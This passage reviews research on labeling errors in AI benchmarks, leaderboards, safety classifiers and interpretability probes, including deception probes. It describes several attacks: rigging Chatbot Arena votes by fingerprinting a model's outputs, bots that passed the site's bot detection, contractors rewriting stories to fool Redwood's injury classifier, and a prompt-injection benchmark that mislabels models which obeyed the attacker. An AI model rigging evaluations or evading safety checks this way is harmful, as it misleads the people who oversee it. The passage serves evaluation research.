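The benchmark's maintainers reported lower figures in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They put expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as doubtful.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole benchmark with experts and AI models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the 1,143 isn't a count of wrong answers.

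A better estimate comes from comparing each model's gain on the whole test with its gain on the questions where the team had changed the question or answer. For five of the seven models, the gain on the whole test is 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which suggests that the team changed about a quarter of the text-only questions in a way that could affect scores. Some of those changes only fixed formatting or wording. The table shows accuracy for the three highest-scoring models.

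| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

The revisions didn't reverse the order of any two models on the whole test, but GPT-5.2 rose from third to first on the changed questions. Its gap to Gemini 3 Pro on the whole test narrowed from 7.1 points to 4.9. The formula for independent errors predicts that fixing labels should widen gaps, so the errors evidently didn't affect all models equally.

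Gemini 3 Pro may have handled badly worded questions better, or it may have been trained on some of the original answers. The repairs could also have favored some models, because the team used answers from frontier models as evidence. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, one of the models tested, but Qwen3-Max's gain was similar to the others'.

Flawed questions also made models look overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the revision.

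Audits of other benchmarks count different things, so their percentages aren't comparable. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to check 168 benchmarks and found critical issues in over 25.7% of the tasks. The issues include ambiguous tasks and software conflicts as well as wrong answers.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set and asked three AI models to judge them. One judge confirmed 191 errors, at least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. The number of errors depends heavily on how strict the judging is, much as it did with HLE's experts.

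The rule for labeling an alignment benchmark can itself be wrong. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) examined 24 alignment benchmarks and found that eight had a defect that changed the labels. One of the eight tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Its labels depend on whether the model performed the attacker's task correctly, so a model that obeyed the attacker but made a mistake would presumably count as resisting.

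### Broken rules and hard questions

A low score on a question can mean that someone broke a rule in writing or reviewing it, that the rules let a bad question through, or that the question is hard. HLE has examples of at least the last two. Its review rules included a five-minute limit and, according to The Decoder, didn't require a full accuracy check. A reviewer who approved a wrong answer after five minutes may have followed the instructions exactly. If the writer's instructions required a correct answer, the writer broke a rule, though perhaps in good faith.

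HLE also accepted questions only if leading AI models failed them, and Ríos connects this filter to the high error rate. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models fail all of those but only 20% of the rest. Questions with wrong keys then make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%, of the accepted questions. A benchmark can therefore have many wrong answers even if nearly all its writers were careful.

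Some of the corrections are debatable. One HLE question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the second model would accept the drafts if both models were the same. The original answer was just under 100% of the time, because real hardware introduces small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 100%, which is correct in theory. But the question doesn't specify whether to answer for theory or practice, and changing only the answer leaves that instruction gap in place.

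Models' disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, an AI model with search access checked 998 questions that had been flagged mainly because models preferred a different answer. It confirmed that 238 labels were wrong but found 653 correct, so most of the flagged questions were probably just hard.

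Researchers can keep hard items if they check them carefully. Sun and colleagues built a harder version of their benchmark for judging AI agents, mostly from recordings that had divided their labelers, so deleting every disputed item would have removed most of the test. After senior reviewers settled the labels, the best AI judge still scored below 70%, and the average was 52%.

Not all benchmark errors come from human labelers. The most common cause Land and Bikel found was a mechanical rule, such as treating any response that met a formatting requirement as the better one. Better instructions for labelers wouldn't fix those errors.

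### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to visitors' votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site asks visitors which answer they prefer, so an unusual vote isn't an error, but voting without reading the answers, or voting to promote a particular model, corrupts the results.

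In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated both problems on about 55,000 real votes covering 64 models. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, one of the three models they tracked rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third didn't move.

Random votes don't favor any model, so the changes in rank probably came from chance among closely ranked models with few votes. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons. A five-place change in the middle of the table may therefore represent a small difference in score.

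Rigged votes all shift a ranking in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues tested an attack in which a developer identifies its own model's answers from the probabilities the model gives to each word, then votes for them. Across three models, the method recognized 91–100% of the target model's answers and misattributed 10–13% of other models' answers to it. With 10% of the votes rigged, one model rose from 21st to 17th and another from 36th to 29th. The researchers also submitted 100 automated votes to the real site, all of them ties to avoid distorting the ranking, and got past its bot detection.

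Careless votes are hard to spot because honest people disagree so much. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with unlimited time and help if they needed it. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 (worse than chance) to 0.27. A site that removed voters for disagreeing with others would lose many careful ones. The researchers suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models instead, since people agree more about that than about single answers.

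*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes, about two in a dataset of 57,000, could change Chatbot Arena's top model. This is a worst case, because the votes were chosen with full knowledge of the results. The finding shows that the top two models were almost tied, but it isn't evidence that careless voting had put the wrong one first.

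Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-Bench were much more stable, which they attribute to its expert labelers and carefully designed prompts. But MT-Bench's human comparisons covered only six chatbots, and if their abilities differed widely, the ranking would be stable even with mediocre labels.

Chatbot Arena already limited votes per internet address and looked for voters with abnormal patterns when Zhao and colleagues studied it. *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller site that ran for a few days in October, also counted votes only from people who had enough time to read both answers. In its first stage, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed the checks, so 23% failed. In the second stage, only 9% failed, and voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks. Nobody knows the share of careless votes on Chatbot Arena, but these figures suggest that the 10% in the simulation is plausible. Some of the rejected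 votes may have been honest, since the site discarded every vote from browsers that mostly failed the reading-time check.

### When the failures are rare

Safety evaluations often look for very rare failures. Suppose a model produces 100,000 responses, of which 10 are dangerous, and labelers wrongly flag 0.1% of the safe ones. They would flag about 100 safe responses (0.001 × 99,990). Even if they also catch all 10 dangerous responses, only about 9% of the flagged responses are dangerous, and the measured failure rate is about 11 times the true rate.

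If the developer then fixed half of the real failures, the count would fall from about 110 to 105. But the number of false alarms could easily vary by 20 between tests, so nobody would notice the improvement. This would happen even though the labelers in this example are right 99.9% of the time, which would be accurate enough for most other purposes.

An expert can correct the false alarms by rereading the 110 flagged responses in an afternoon. Missed failures take much longer to find. If the labelers missed 2 of the 10 failures, an expert would have to reread the other 99,900 responses to find them.

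### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, faced this problem when it tried to build a story generator that never injured a character. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which used two models. One added a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the other, the classifier, was meant to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. A failure was a continuation that introduced an injury and that the classifier accepted.

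Under the guideline, labelers were supposed to answer "Yes" if, on the most natural reading, the continuation introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an existing one was worse than expected. The injury had to have started by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries. A separate document covered edge cases and gave examples.

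More than 100 people labeled the data, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Redwood checked that labelers understood the task by having them label ten gold items chosen by its staff, and later audited a sample of their work. Labelers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and Redwood treated "Unsure" as injurious in training.

Only 11% of the training items had more than one label. When those labels conflicted, a staff member's label took priority, followed by the most common answer. Ties went to the more injurious label. This rule made the classifier more cautious, which did little harm in this project. The final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but people rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

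Two people labeled every test item, and a more trusted auditor settled their disagreements. The labelers disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 ordinary items (0.39%) and on 351 adversarial items, which contractors had rewritten to fool the classifier. Redwood gives the adversarial figure as 10.2%, which implies a total of about 3,440 items. That is over twice the 1,584 in the final adversarial test set, so the percentage may come from a larger pool.

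Redwood estimated that between 2 and 5 of every 100,000 continuations its classifiers accepted were injurious. Labelers disagreed on ordinary items at roughly 80 to 180 times that rate. With one label per item, labeling errors could have far outnumbered the classifiers' actual failures.

The second label and the auditor seem to have removed most of the false alarms. The final classifier accepted about 74,000 items labeled harmless and only 2 labeled injurious. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have added about 74 apparent failures, so the rate on accepted items must have been far lower.

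Injuries that both labelers missed are harder to rule out, because the auditor never saw those items. If labelers made mistakes at the same rate on every item, 391 disagreements would imply less than one item that both got wrong. But mistakes were probably more common on items with an injury. If every disagreement involved one of the 2,447 injurious items, each labeler would have missed about 9% of injuries, and both would have missed about 19. The classifier may have rejected most of those, but accepting even a few would have doubled the failure count.

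The failures that Redwood did count were mostly borderline. Its four classifiers each missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious items, four different items in total. The researchers called just one of these clearly injurious, a line implying that a character named Alex had died. Another was a remark that Logan "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean he had been hurt, ill or drunk.

The baseline classifier and the final one, which was trained on adversarial examples, each missed two items. If only the clear case counts, the baseline missed one and the final classifier missed none. Redwood concluded that the failure rates were too close to tell apart, and a difference of one item wouldn't change that conclusion.

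Labeling mattered more in the adversarial test. Because of a miscommunication with the labeling company, the ordinary test set had no "Unsure" option, and Redwood removed it from the adversarial set for consistency. Labelers then had to choose "Yes" or "No" even for borderline items. In one, John promises to send a message about the weather if he manages to wound a man, and the continuation is a text from him predicting snow. Labelers marked many borderline items as injurious, and each counted as a successful attack on the classifier.

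Contractors using Redwood's rewriting tool took 13 minutes on average to fool the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. The successful attacks on the final classifier tended to be milder, so a stricter standard would probably have excluded more of them and made the improvement look larger. But a stricter standard wouldn't have made the classifier safe. After about an hour with the same tool, one of Redwood's researchers got a classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

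## What do labeling errors do to interpretability research?

Labeling errors can lead researchers to misidentify what they find inside a model. Random errors mostly weaken a finding, but a mistake that labelers share can produce a clear, repeatable result about the wrong thing. There is little direct evidence that this happens. Researchers have measured how noisy human ratings of explanations are and have flipped concept labels on purpose, but no one seems to have published an experiment in which they trained a probe on labels from people known to have broken their guideline. For probes, the argument is based on arithmetic and on how labelers behave in other work.

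In interpretability research, people label the examples used to train probes, name a model's neurons and other internal features, and rate whether a proposed explanation of a feature fits.

### What a probe learns from wrong labels

A probe works on activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses a simple recipe. Take equal numbers of texts with and without the concept, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

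direction = average with the concept − average without it

The probe scores a new text by how far its activations lie along this direction and flags the text if the score is past the midpoint between the two groups.

If labelers flip a share e of the labels in each group at random, each group's average becomes a mixture of the two original averages. The difference between the groups' averages shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its original length but still points the same way. However, averages over a limited number of texts also contain chance variation, which doesn't shrink, so the learned direction gets noisier.

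That study used 5,000 texts per group and activations of 2,304 numbers. If the true difference is three times as long as the typical chance variation in any one number, the direction learned from perfect labels would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The similarity would fall to 0.88 with 20% of labels flipped and to 0.53 with 40% flipped. With 40% flipped, using ten times as many texts would raise it to 0.89.

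More texts don't help when the errors follow a rule. Suppose a guideline tells labelers to mark answers in which a chatbot deliberately misleads the user, and they take a shortcut by marking any answer that hedges. In this invented dataset, the chatbot lies more confidently than it tells the truth:

| | Hedged, so marked "deceptive" | Not hedged, so marked "honest" |
|---|---|---|
| Really deceptive | 100 | 400 |
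| Really honest | 250 | 250 |

Only 29% of the answers marked "deceptive" are deceptive, compared with 62% of those marked "honest". If hedging and deception each shift the activations by one unit, in separate directions, subtracting the averages gives:

direction = 1 × hedging − 0.33 × deception

The probe now detects hedging and counts real deception as slight evidence of honesty. On a test set labeled by the same rule, it would score 100% in this idealized case because it makes the same mistakes as the labelers. Against the true labels, it correctly classifies only 100 hedged lies and 250 plain honest answers, an accuracy of 35%, which is worse than tossing a coin. If half the labels followed the shortcut and half were correct, the probe's direction would be 0.36 × deception + 0.31 × hedging, so it would respond to both about equally.

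Two findings suggest that real labelers would err in this direction, though neither comes from people labeling data for a probe. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) notes that people are poor at spotting deception because they tend to believe what they read, which makes them unreliable labelers of it. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

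The guideline could also be at fault. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for different kinds of deception, and its test cases range from role-play to deliberate underperformance. If the only instruction is to "mark deception", labelers have to decide for themselves whether a chatbot playing a villain counts.

Probes can also learn the wrong feature when the labels are correct. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lies and deception on models playing characters with false beliefs, and found that a probe's training data affected how well it distinguished the intended concept from correlated ones. One of the eight was trained on simple true and false statements about cities and translations, which are hard to mislabel. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise found that concept probes often reach high accuracy while relying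 heavily on correlated features.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe almost perfectly separated an honest model from one trained to give wrong answers. When the researchers paraphrased the questions, the probe's score fell from nearly 1.0 to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained to separate two models that differed in some unrelated way did just as well as the original. A high test score is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects the concept it is named after, regardless of who labeled the data.

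Many deception datasets now avoid human judgment. *Telling FIBS* (2026) built 163,016 transcripts, mostly by adding questions such as "Did you answer accurately?" to existing datasets, and filtered the labels with AI judges. It estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. A dataset like this avoids errors from tired labelers, but it could still contain errors from a mistaken rule that the judges share.

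*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) reports the closest experiment on noisy probe labels, which flipped the labels recording the setting each example came from and left the concept labels unchanged. With half of the setting labels flipped, which makes them random, the concept direction kept a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original, while the directions specific to each setting fell to 0.24. The flipped labels mostly damaged the directions they defined, which fits the arithmetic above but doesn't test it.

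### Naming neurons and features

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of when each neuron in GPT-2 activates. A second copy of GPT-4 used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on new text, and the explanation's score measured how closely the predictions tracked the real activity. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations scored at least 0.8.

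Contractors wrote explanations to compare with GPT-4's and also judged GPT-4's explanations. Atkinson and Feucht's summary of the work, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), reports that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, but does not give the number of contractors or how often they agreed. The human ratings were meant to check the automatic score, so the check would have been weaker than it looked if contractors had favored explanations that merely sounded precise.

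Later that year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, split a small model's activity into thousands of "features", hoping each would stand for one thing. They wanted to know whether features were easier to understand than neurons, and wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment. One author, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without being told which were features and which were neurons.

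His rubric covered how confident he was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and whether it matched both the text that activated the feature and the words the feature made more likely. He scored samples ranging from weak to strong activity, because many neurons seem to have one meaning until you look at their weaker responses. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis.

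Bricken and colleagues describe only one rater, so there is no rate of agreement between raters. Blinding guards against favoritism, but the differences were so large that an expert could probably often guess whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. Still, ordinary carelessness can't explain a gap this wide, and features also did better than neurons in separate tests where Claude predicted their activity.

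A feature's label can be accurate and still mislead. Three of the features responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of characters. One responded more strongly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that encode readable text. A labeler who called all three "base64" would have been right about every example but missed these differences.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyzed a public collection of feature names written by people and found the names averaged 2.98 words. Seventy of the features also had notes, and 39 of those notes contained qualifiers such as "mostly" or "except". The people who wrote the notes evidently knew the names were incomplete, but anyone who uses only the names misses these qualifiers. The incomplete names are closer to a gap in the instructions than a violation of them, unless the guideline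 said how specific a name had to be.

### Asking people whether an explanation fits

In the usual test, raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether a proposed explanation of the neuron describes them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of those inputs that contain the concept. If a neuron responds only to border collies and the explanation is "dog", raters who follow the instructions correctly will approve every picture, and the explanation will get a perfect score even though the neuron doesn't respond to most dogs.

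In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. The network's activity determined the right answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly instead of relying on opinions or agreement. They tested 767 units from nine models, with 30 people per unit.

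They recruited workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. Each worker did 40 real trials and five obvious catch trials. The researchers threw out a worker's results for any of the following:

- getting more than one catch trial wrong
- spending under 15 seconds on the instructions
- finishing in under 135 seconds or taking over 2,500
- choosing the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time
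- needing more than three attempts at the practice trials

Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed. Another 10,570 failed only because the worker had taken part before. The remaining 46,740, or 35% of the total, were rejected for other reasons. This may be the best available measure of people not following instructions in an interpretability study, but it is rough because it includes people who took a long break and counts every answer from a rejected worker, even the careful ones.

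This kind of filtering matters. Participants who passed were right about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs. If a third of the answers had come from people clicking at random, that score would have been about 70%.

Catch trials don't reveal whether an attentive person is doing the intended task. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a trial in which the images that didn't activate the unit made it obvious that the unit wasn't a corn detector, so participants could rule out the picture of corn without knowing what the unit did respond to. The paper's control experiment replaced the informative images with nearly uninformative ones. If the task measured only how well people understood the unit, participants should then have been right about half the time. Zimmermann and colleagues deliberately didn't tell participants what strategy to use, so participants who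 eliminated the wrong answer weren't breaking any instructions.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of neurons on all kinds of images, not only those that activate a neuron most strongly. Raters saw a concept, such as "lizard", with 15 images and selected the ones that contained it. The researchers then checked how well these labels tracked the neuron's activity. Judged against the labels in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, the raters were wrong 13% of the time. A larger test in the updated version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), found an error rate of about 23%. ImageNet's labels also contain mistakes, so the raters may have been right in some of these cases.

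The workers had approval rates above 98%. They earned $0.05 for a task that took about 15 seconds, or roughly one second per image. The updated study reports these agreement figures:

| Who rated | What they rated | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 10 test neurons with fairly clear concepts | 0.395 |
| Three of the researchers | Samples for the same 10 neurons | 0.774 |
| Crowd workers | Main study, ResNet-50 model | 0.274 |
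| Crowd workers | Main study, ViT model | 0.191 |

In the test, the researchers agreed about the same neurons far more often than the crowd workers did, so ambiguity probably wasn't the main reason the workers disagreed. The researchers may also have shared an understanding of the task that the instructions didn't convey. In the main study, some explanations were unusable. One method sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which even a careful rater couldn't match to pictures. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the low agreement to poor responses, ambiguity and bad explanations, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

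A 23% error rate severely distorts the labels for a rare concept. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a typical rater will mark about 8 of them and 228 images that have no lizard. Even if a neuron detected lizards perfectly, its correlation with that rater's labels would be just 0.13. A majority vote among three raters would raise it to 0.21.

To correct for labeling errors, the researchers combine the ratings with a prior, an estimate of how likely the concept is to be present before anyone rates the image. If 5% of images contain the concept and two of three raters say it is present, the chance that it is present is only 15%. If all three say so, the chance is 66%. Like other ways of combining labels, this works only if raters make mistakes independently.

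The best explanation method's score on the ViT model ranged from 0.10 to 0.25, depending on how researchers combined the same ratings. It came first every time, so its rank was more trustworthy than its score.

Some recent studies use only two or three raters. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged explanations of 40 features. They agreed closely on how plausible each explanation was (weighted kappa 0.841), but less on how a feature's inputs related to its effects (0.576). For *C²R* (2026), three annotators recruited at a university each made 450 predictions about when 30 features would be active. Their predictions matched an AI grader's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.74. The match rate may be high partly because features are usually inactive.

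### Models that predict through labeled concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have labeled, such as "grey back" or "orange beak", and then uses only those concepts to make its final prediction, for example the species of a bird. The predicted concepts serve as the model's explanation, and an expert can correct one and see the final prediction change. Because the model reasons through the labeled concepts, errors in the labels affect both its explanation and its answer.

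In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped concept labels in two datasets, one of birds and one of other animals. The table shows accuracy after training on the flipped labels.

| Labels flipped | Bird concepts | Bird species | Bird species, after correcting every concept | Animal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
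| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

In the last row, the model can barely identify a bird, even though its concept accuracy still looks respectable. The errors weren't spread evenly across the 112 concepts. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and with 40% of labels flipped, the model was right about these only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most for identification all belonged to this less accurate group.

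Rarity probably explains part of this. Suppose 5% of birds have an orange beak. After 40% of the labels flip, only 7% of the birds labeled "orange beak" have one, compared with 3% of the rest. The difference between the two groups' averages shrinks to 4% of its original length. If half of all birds had orange beaks, as in the balanced datasets that probes usually learn from, it would shrink only to 20%.

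Correcting the concepts by hand doesn't fully repair the model, because it has also learned the wrong connections between concepts and species. With 40% of labels flipped, the model relied less on useful concepts and more on irrelevant ones. A more robust training method raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% when 20% of labels were flipped, but the gain was slightly larger with clean labels.

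Park and colleagues tested only randomly flipped labels. If every labeler called brown beaks orange, the model might still identify birds well, but its explanation would be false. Correcting "orange beak" to its true value could then make the prediction worse.

### Changing the model instead of asking people

Researchers can also change a feature inside the model and observe the effect. Bricken and colleagues turned features off to see which predictions got worse, and held others at a high value to see what the model wrote. The resulting text matched their interpretations of those features.

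In one case, this kind of test showed that the label was wrong rather than the feature. The researchers had a feature that seemed to detect DNA sequences, and they labeled text as DNA with a simple rule that looked for strings of A, T, C and G. The feature also responded to the punctuation in "5'-TCT", which the rule didn't count as DNA. Turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed, so the feature was helping the model prepare for DNA.

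Bills and colleagues proposed a similar check for explanations, in which they replaced a neuron's activity with what the explanation predicted and measured how much the model's output changed. This was expensive, so they mostly relied on the correlation score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested their explanations and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect. For the 0.6% of neurons with the highest scores, the explanations had a precision of 0.64, where 1 would mean no false alarms.

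A causal test can fail even when the labels are correct. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a direction that distinguished repeated from non-repeated mentions in a prompt, a distinction that requires no judgment to label. If that information had been causing the model's mistakes, subtracting the direction should have improved accuracy. Accuracy instead fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when the researchers subtracted four times as much. A probe can correctly read information that the model doesn't use in the way researchers expect.

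A successful test can also mislead, because someone has to judge the model's new behavior. Suppose researchers strengthen the direction found by the faulty deception probe, and the chatbot starts hedging more. If the same labelers review the answers, they will report more deception, and the experiment will seem to confirm that the probe detects deception. The researchers could avoid this by asking questions with known answers and counting how many the chatbot answers falsely, but they would miss answers that mislead the user without stating anything false.

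## Which checks detect instruction failures at scale?

Automated checks are good at finding labelers who click at random, rush or contradict themselves. They are much worse at finding people who carefully apply the wrong rule, especially when most of the workforce does the same. Nearly every check compares a label with a reference, such as another person's label or a model's prediction, and a widespread mistake often appears in both. To find those mistakes, the people who wrote the guideline have to read some of the labels themselves, including ones that passed every other check.

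### Screening tests and gold items

In a screening test, applicants label items with known answers before they start paid work. The test costs little because each person takes it once. It removes people who can't do the task or who have misread a part of the guideline that the test covers. It doesn't measure how carefully someone will work on their two-hundredth item of the day, and applicants can ask a chatbot for the answers.

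Gold items continue the test during the work. The developer mixes items with known answers into each batch and counts the labeler's mistakes. Suppose each labeler gets 20 gold items and passes with at most two errors. If the labeler gets each one wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of passing is:

(1 − e)²⁰ + 20e(1 − e)¹⁹ + 190e²(1 − e)¹⁸

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two errors. A labeler with a 20% error rate passes about 21% of the time (0.012 + 0.058 + 0.137), and one with a 5% error rate fails about 8% of the time. Using more items makes both outcomes rarer:

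| Gold items | Errors allowed | Labeler with a 20% error rate passes | Labeler with a 5% error rate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 21% | 8% |
| 50 | 5 | 5% | 4% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.6% | 1% |

The extra items matter most when good labelers far outnumber bad ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelers have a 20% error rate and the other 900 have a 5% error rate. With 20 gold items each, about 79 bad labelers and 68 good ones fail, so nearly half of those who fail are good labelers. With 100 items each, about 99 bad labelers and 10 good ones fail.

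Even 100 items don't settle borderline cases. A labeler whose true error rate is 10%, exactly at the limit, passes 68% of the time with 20 items and 58% of the time with 100. When there are only two options, a labeler with a 20% error rate may have ignored 40% of the items, because a random click is right half the time.

Gold items take up paid time. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, 20 gold items are 2% of the work and 100 are 10%. Reusing a small set is cheaper, but labelers can learn to recognize it or share the answers.

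Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold items for preference data should have clear answers and look like ordinary items. They select candidates by running a reward model on unlabeled pairs and keeping those with the highest-confidence predictions, which experts can then check. On most of the six public datasets they tried, the reward model's predictions matched the human labels for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

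In an experiment with 90 people, they compared these realistic gold items with obvious ones, which contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they measured how accurately people did the rest of the work, comparing those who answered every gold item correctly with those who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy was larger for the realistic items. Some of this is expected, because a realistic item tests skill as well as attention. The result shows that realistic items are better at identifying accurate labelers, but it doesn't show that they make anyone more accurate.

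If a developer chooses gold items with a reward model, labelers who use shortcuts can still pass. For example, if the model scores long responses too highly, the longer response will tend to win in the pairs where the model's predictions are most certain. The developer can fix this by adding pairs where the shorter response is clearly better, but only if it has thought of that shortcut. Gold items can't test cases that the guideline leaves open, because those cases have no correct answer.

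### Attention checks, repeated items and overlap

An instruction to select the first option is an attention check. It takes seconds, but it catches only people who aren't reading.

Repeated items test whether a labeler gives the same answer twice. The developer should space the repeats far enough apart for the labeler to forget the first answer. It should also swap the positions of the responses, because someone who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest repeating items with different wording to find judgments that depend on phrasing.

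Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare repeated items with expert review. In their model, a labeler judges a share q of the items carefully and answers the rest at random. The expected agreement rates are:

agreement with an expert = 1/2 + qk/2

agreement with own earlier answer = 1/2 + q(1 − d)/2

Here k measures how strongly careful labelers and experts favor the same responses, and d measures how often a careful labeler changes their mind. Suppose most items are close calls, so that careful labelers and experts each choose the more popular response 75% of the time. Then k is 0.25, and a fully careful labeler agrees with the expert on 62.5% of items, while one who is careful on only 80% of items agrees on 60%. Telling these two labelers apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 4,100 expert-checked items.

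If d is 0.1, the same two labelers would agree with themselves on 95% and 86% of repeated items, and about 110 items would be enough. Expert review works better when the guideline gives clear answers. If careful labelers and experts each choose the right response 95% of the time, about 190 expert-checked items would be enough.

Experts can improve on these figures by giving more weight to clear-cut items. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, even with the best possible test, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 items per labeler on three of four public datasets. They point out that if a labeler produces 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well hire the experts to do the labeling.

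Someone who copies a chatbot's answers may pass a repeat test, and so will a labeler who makes the same mistake every time.

Having two or more people label the same item can catch this kind of mistake if the others don't make it too. Giving 10% of the items to a second person adds 10% to the number of labels. At that rate, someone who labels 1,000 items shares about 100 with colleagues, but someone who labels 24 shares only two or three, too few to judge them by.

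None of these methods suits ordinary chatbot users, who write their own prompts and have no obligation to answer twice. A developer could instead use Cai and Li's method, which infers attentiveness from how often a user picks the better of two models. If that model's response is better on 70% of prompts, the developer would need about 60 votes to tell an attentive user from a careless one. However, a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would look careless.

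### Paying for accuracy

Developers can use the results of these checks to set pay, most simply by giving a bonus to everyone who passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues model how far a company falls short of the result it would get if it could observe each labeler's effort directly. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under an all-or-nothing bonus, and in proportion to 1/n when pay rises steadily with the measured score. Going from 25 checked items to 100 would cut the shortfall by a factor of 2.4 with the all-or-nothing bonus and by a factor of 4 with steadily rising pay.

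The all-or-nothing bonus improves more slowly because labelers can adjust their effort to it. Checking more items makes the result depend less on luck, so a labeler can safely aim just above the pass mark and work no harder than that requires.

These results come from a mathematical model, and the real effect of bonuses is less certain. Bonuses made no meaningful difference in *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment on correcting labels suggested by an AI. If a bonus depends on agreement with colleagues, it also rewards labelers for guessing the popular answer, even when they think the guideline favors another.

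### Activity logs and hidden AI use

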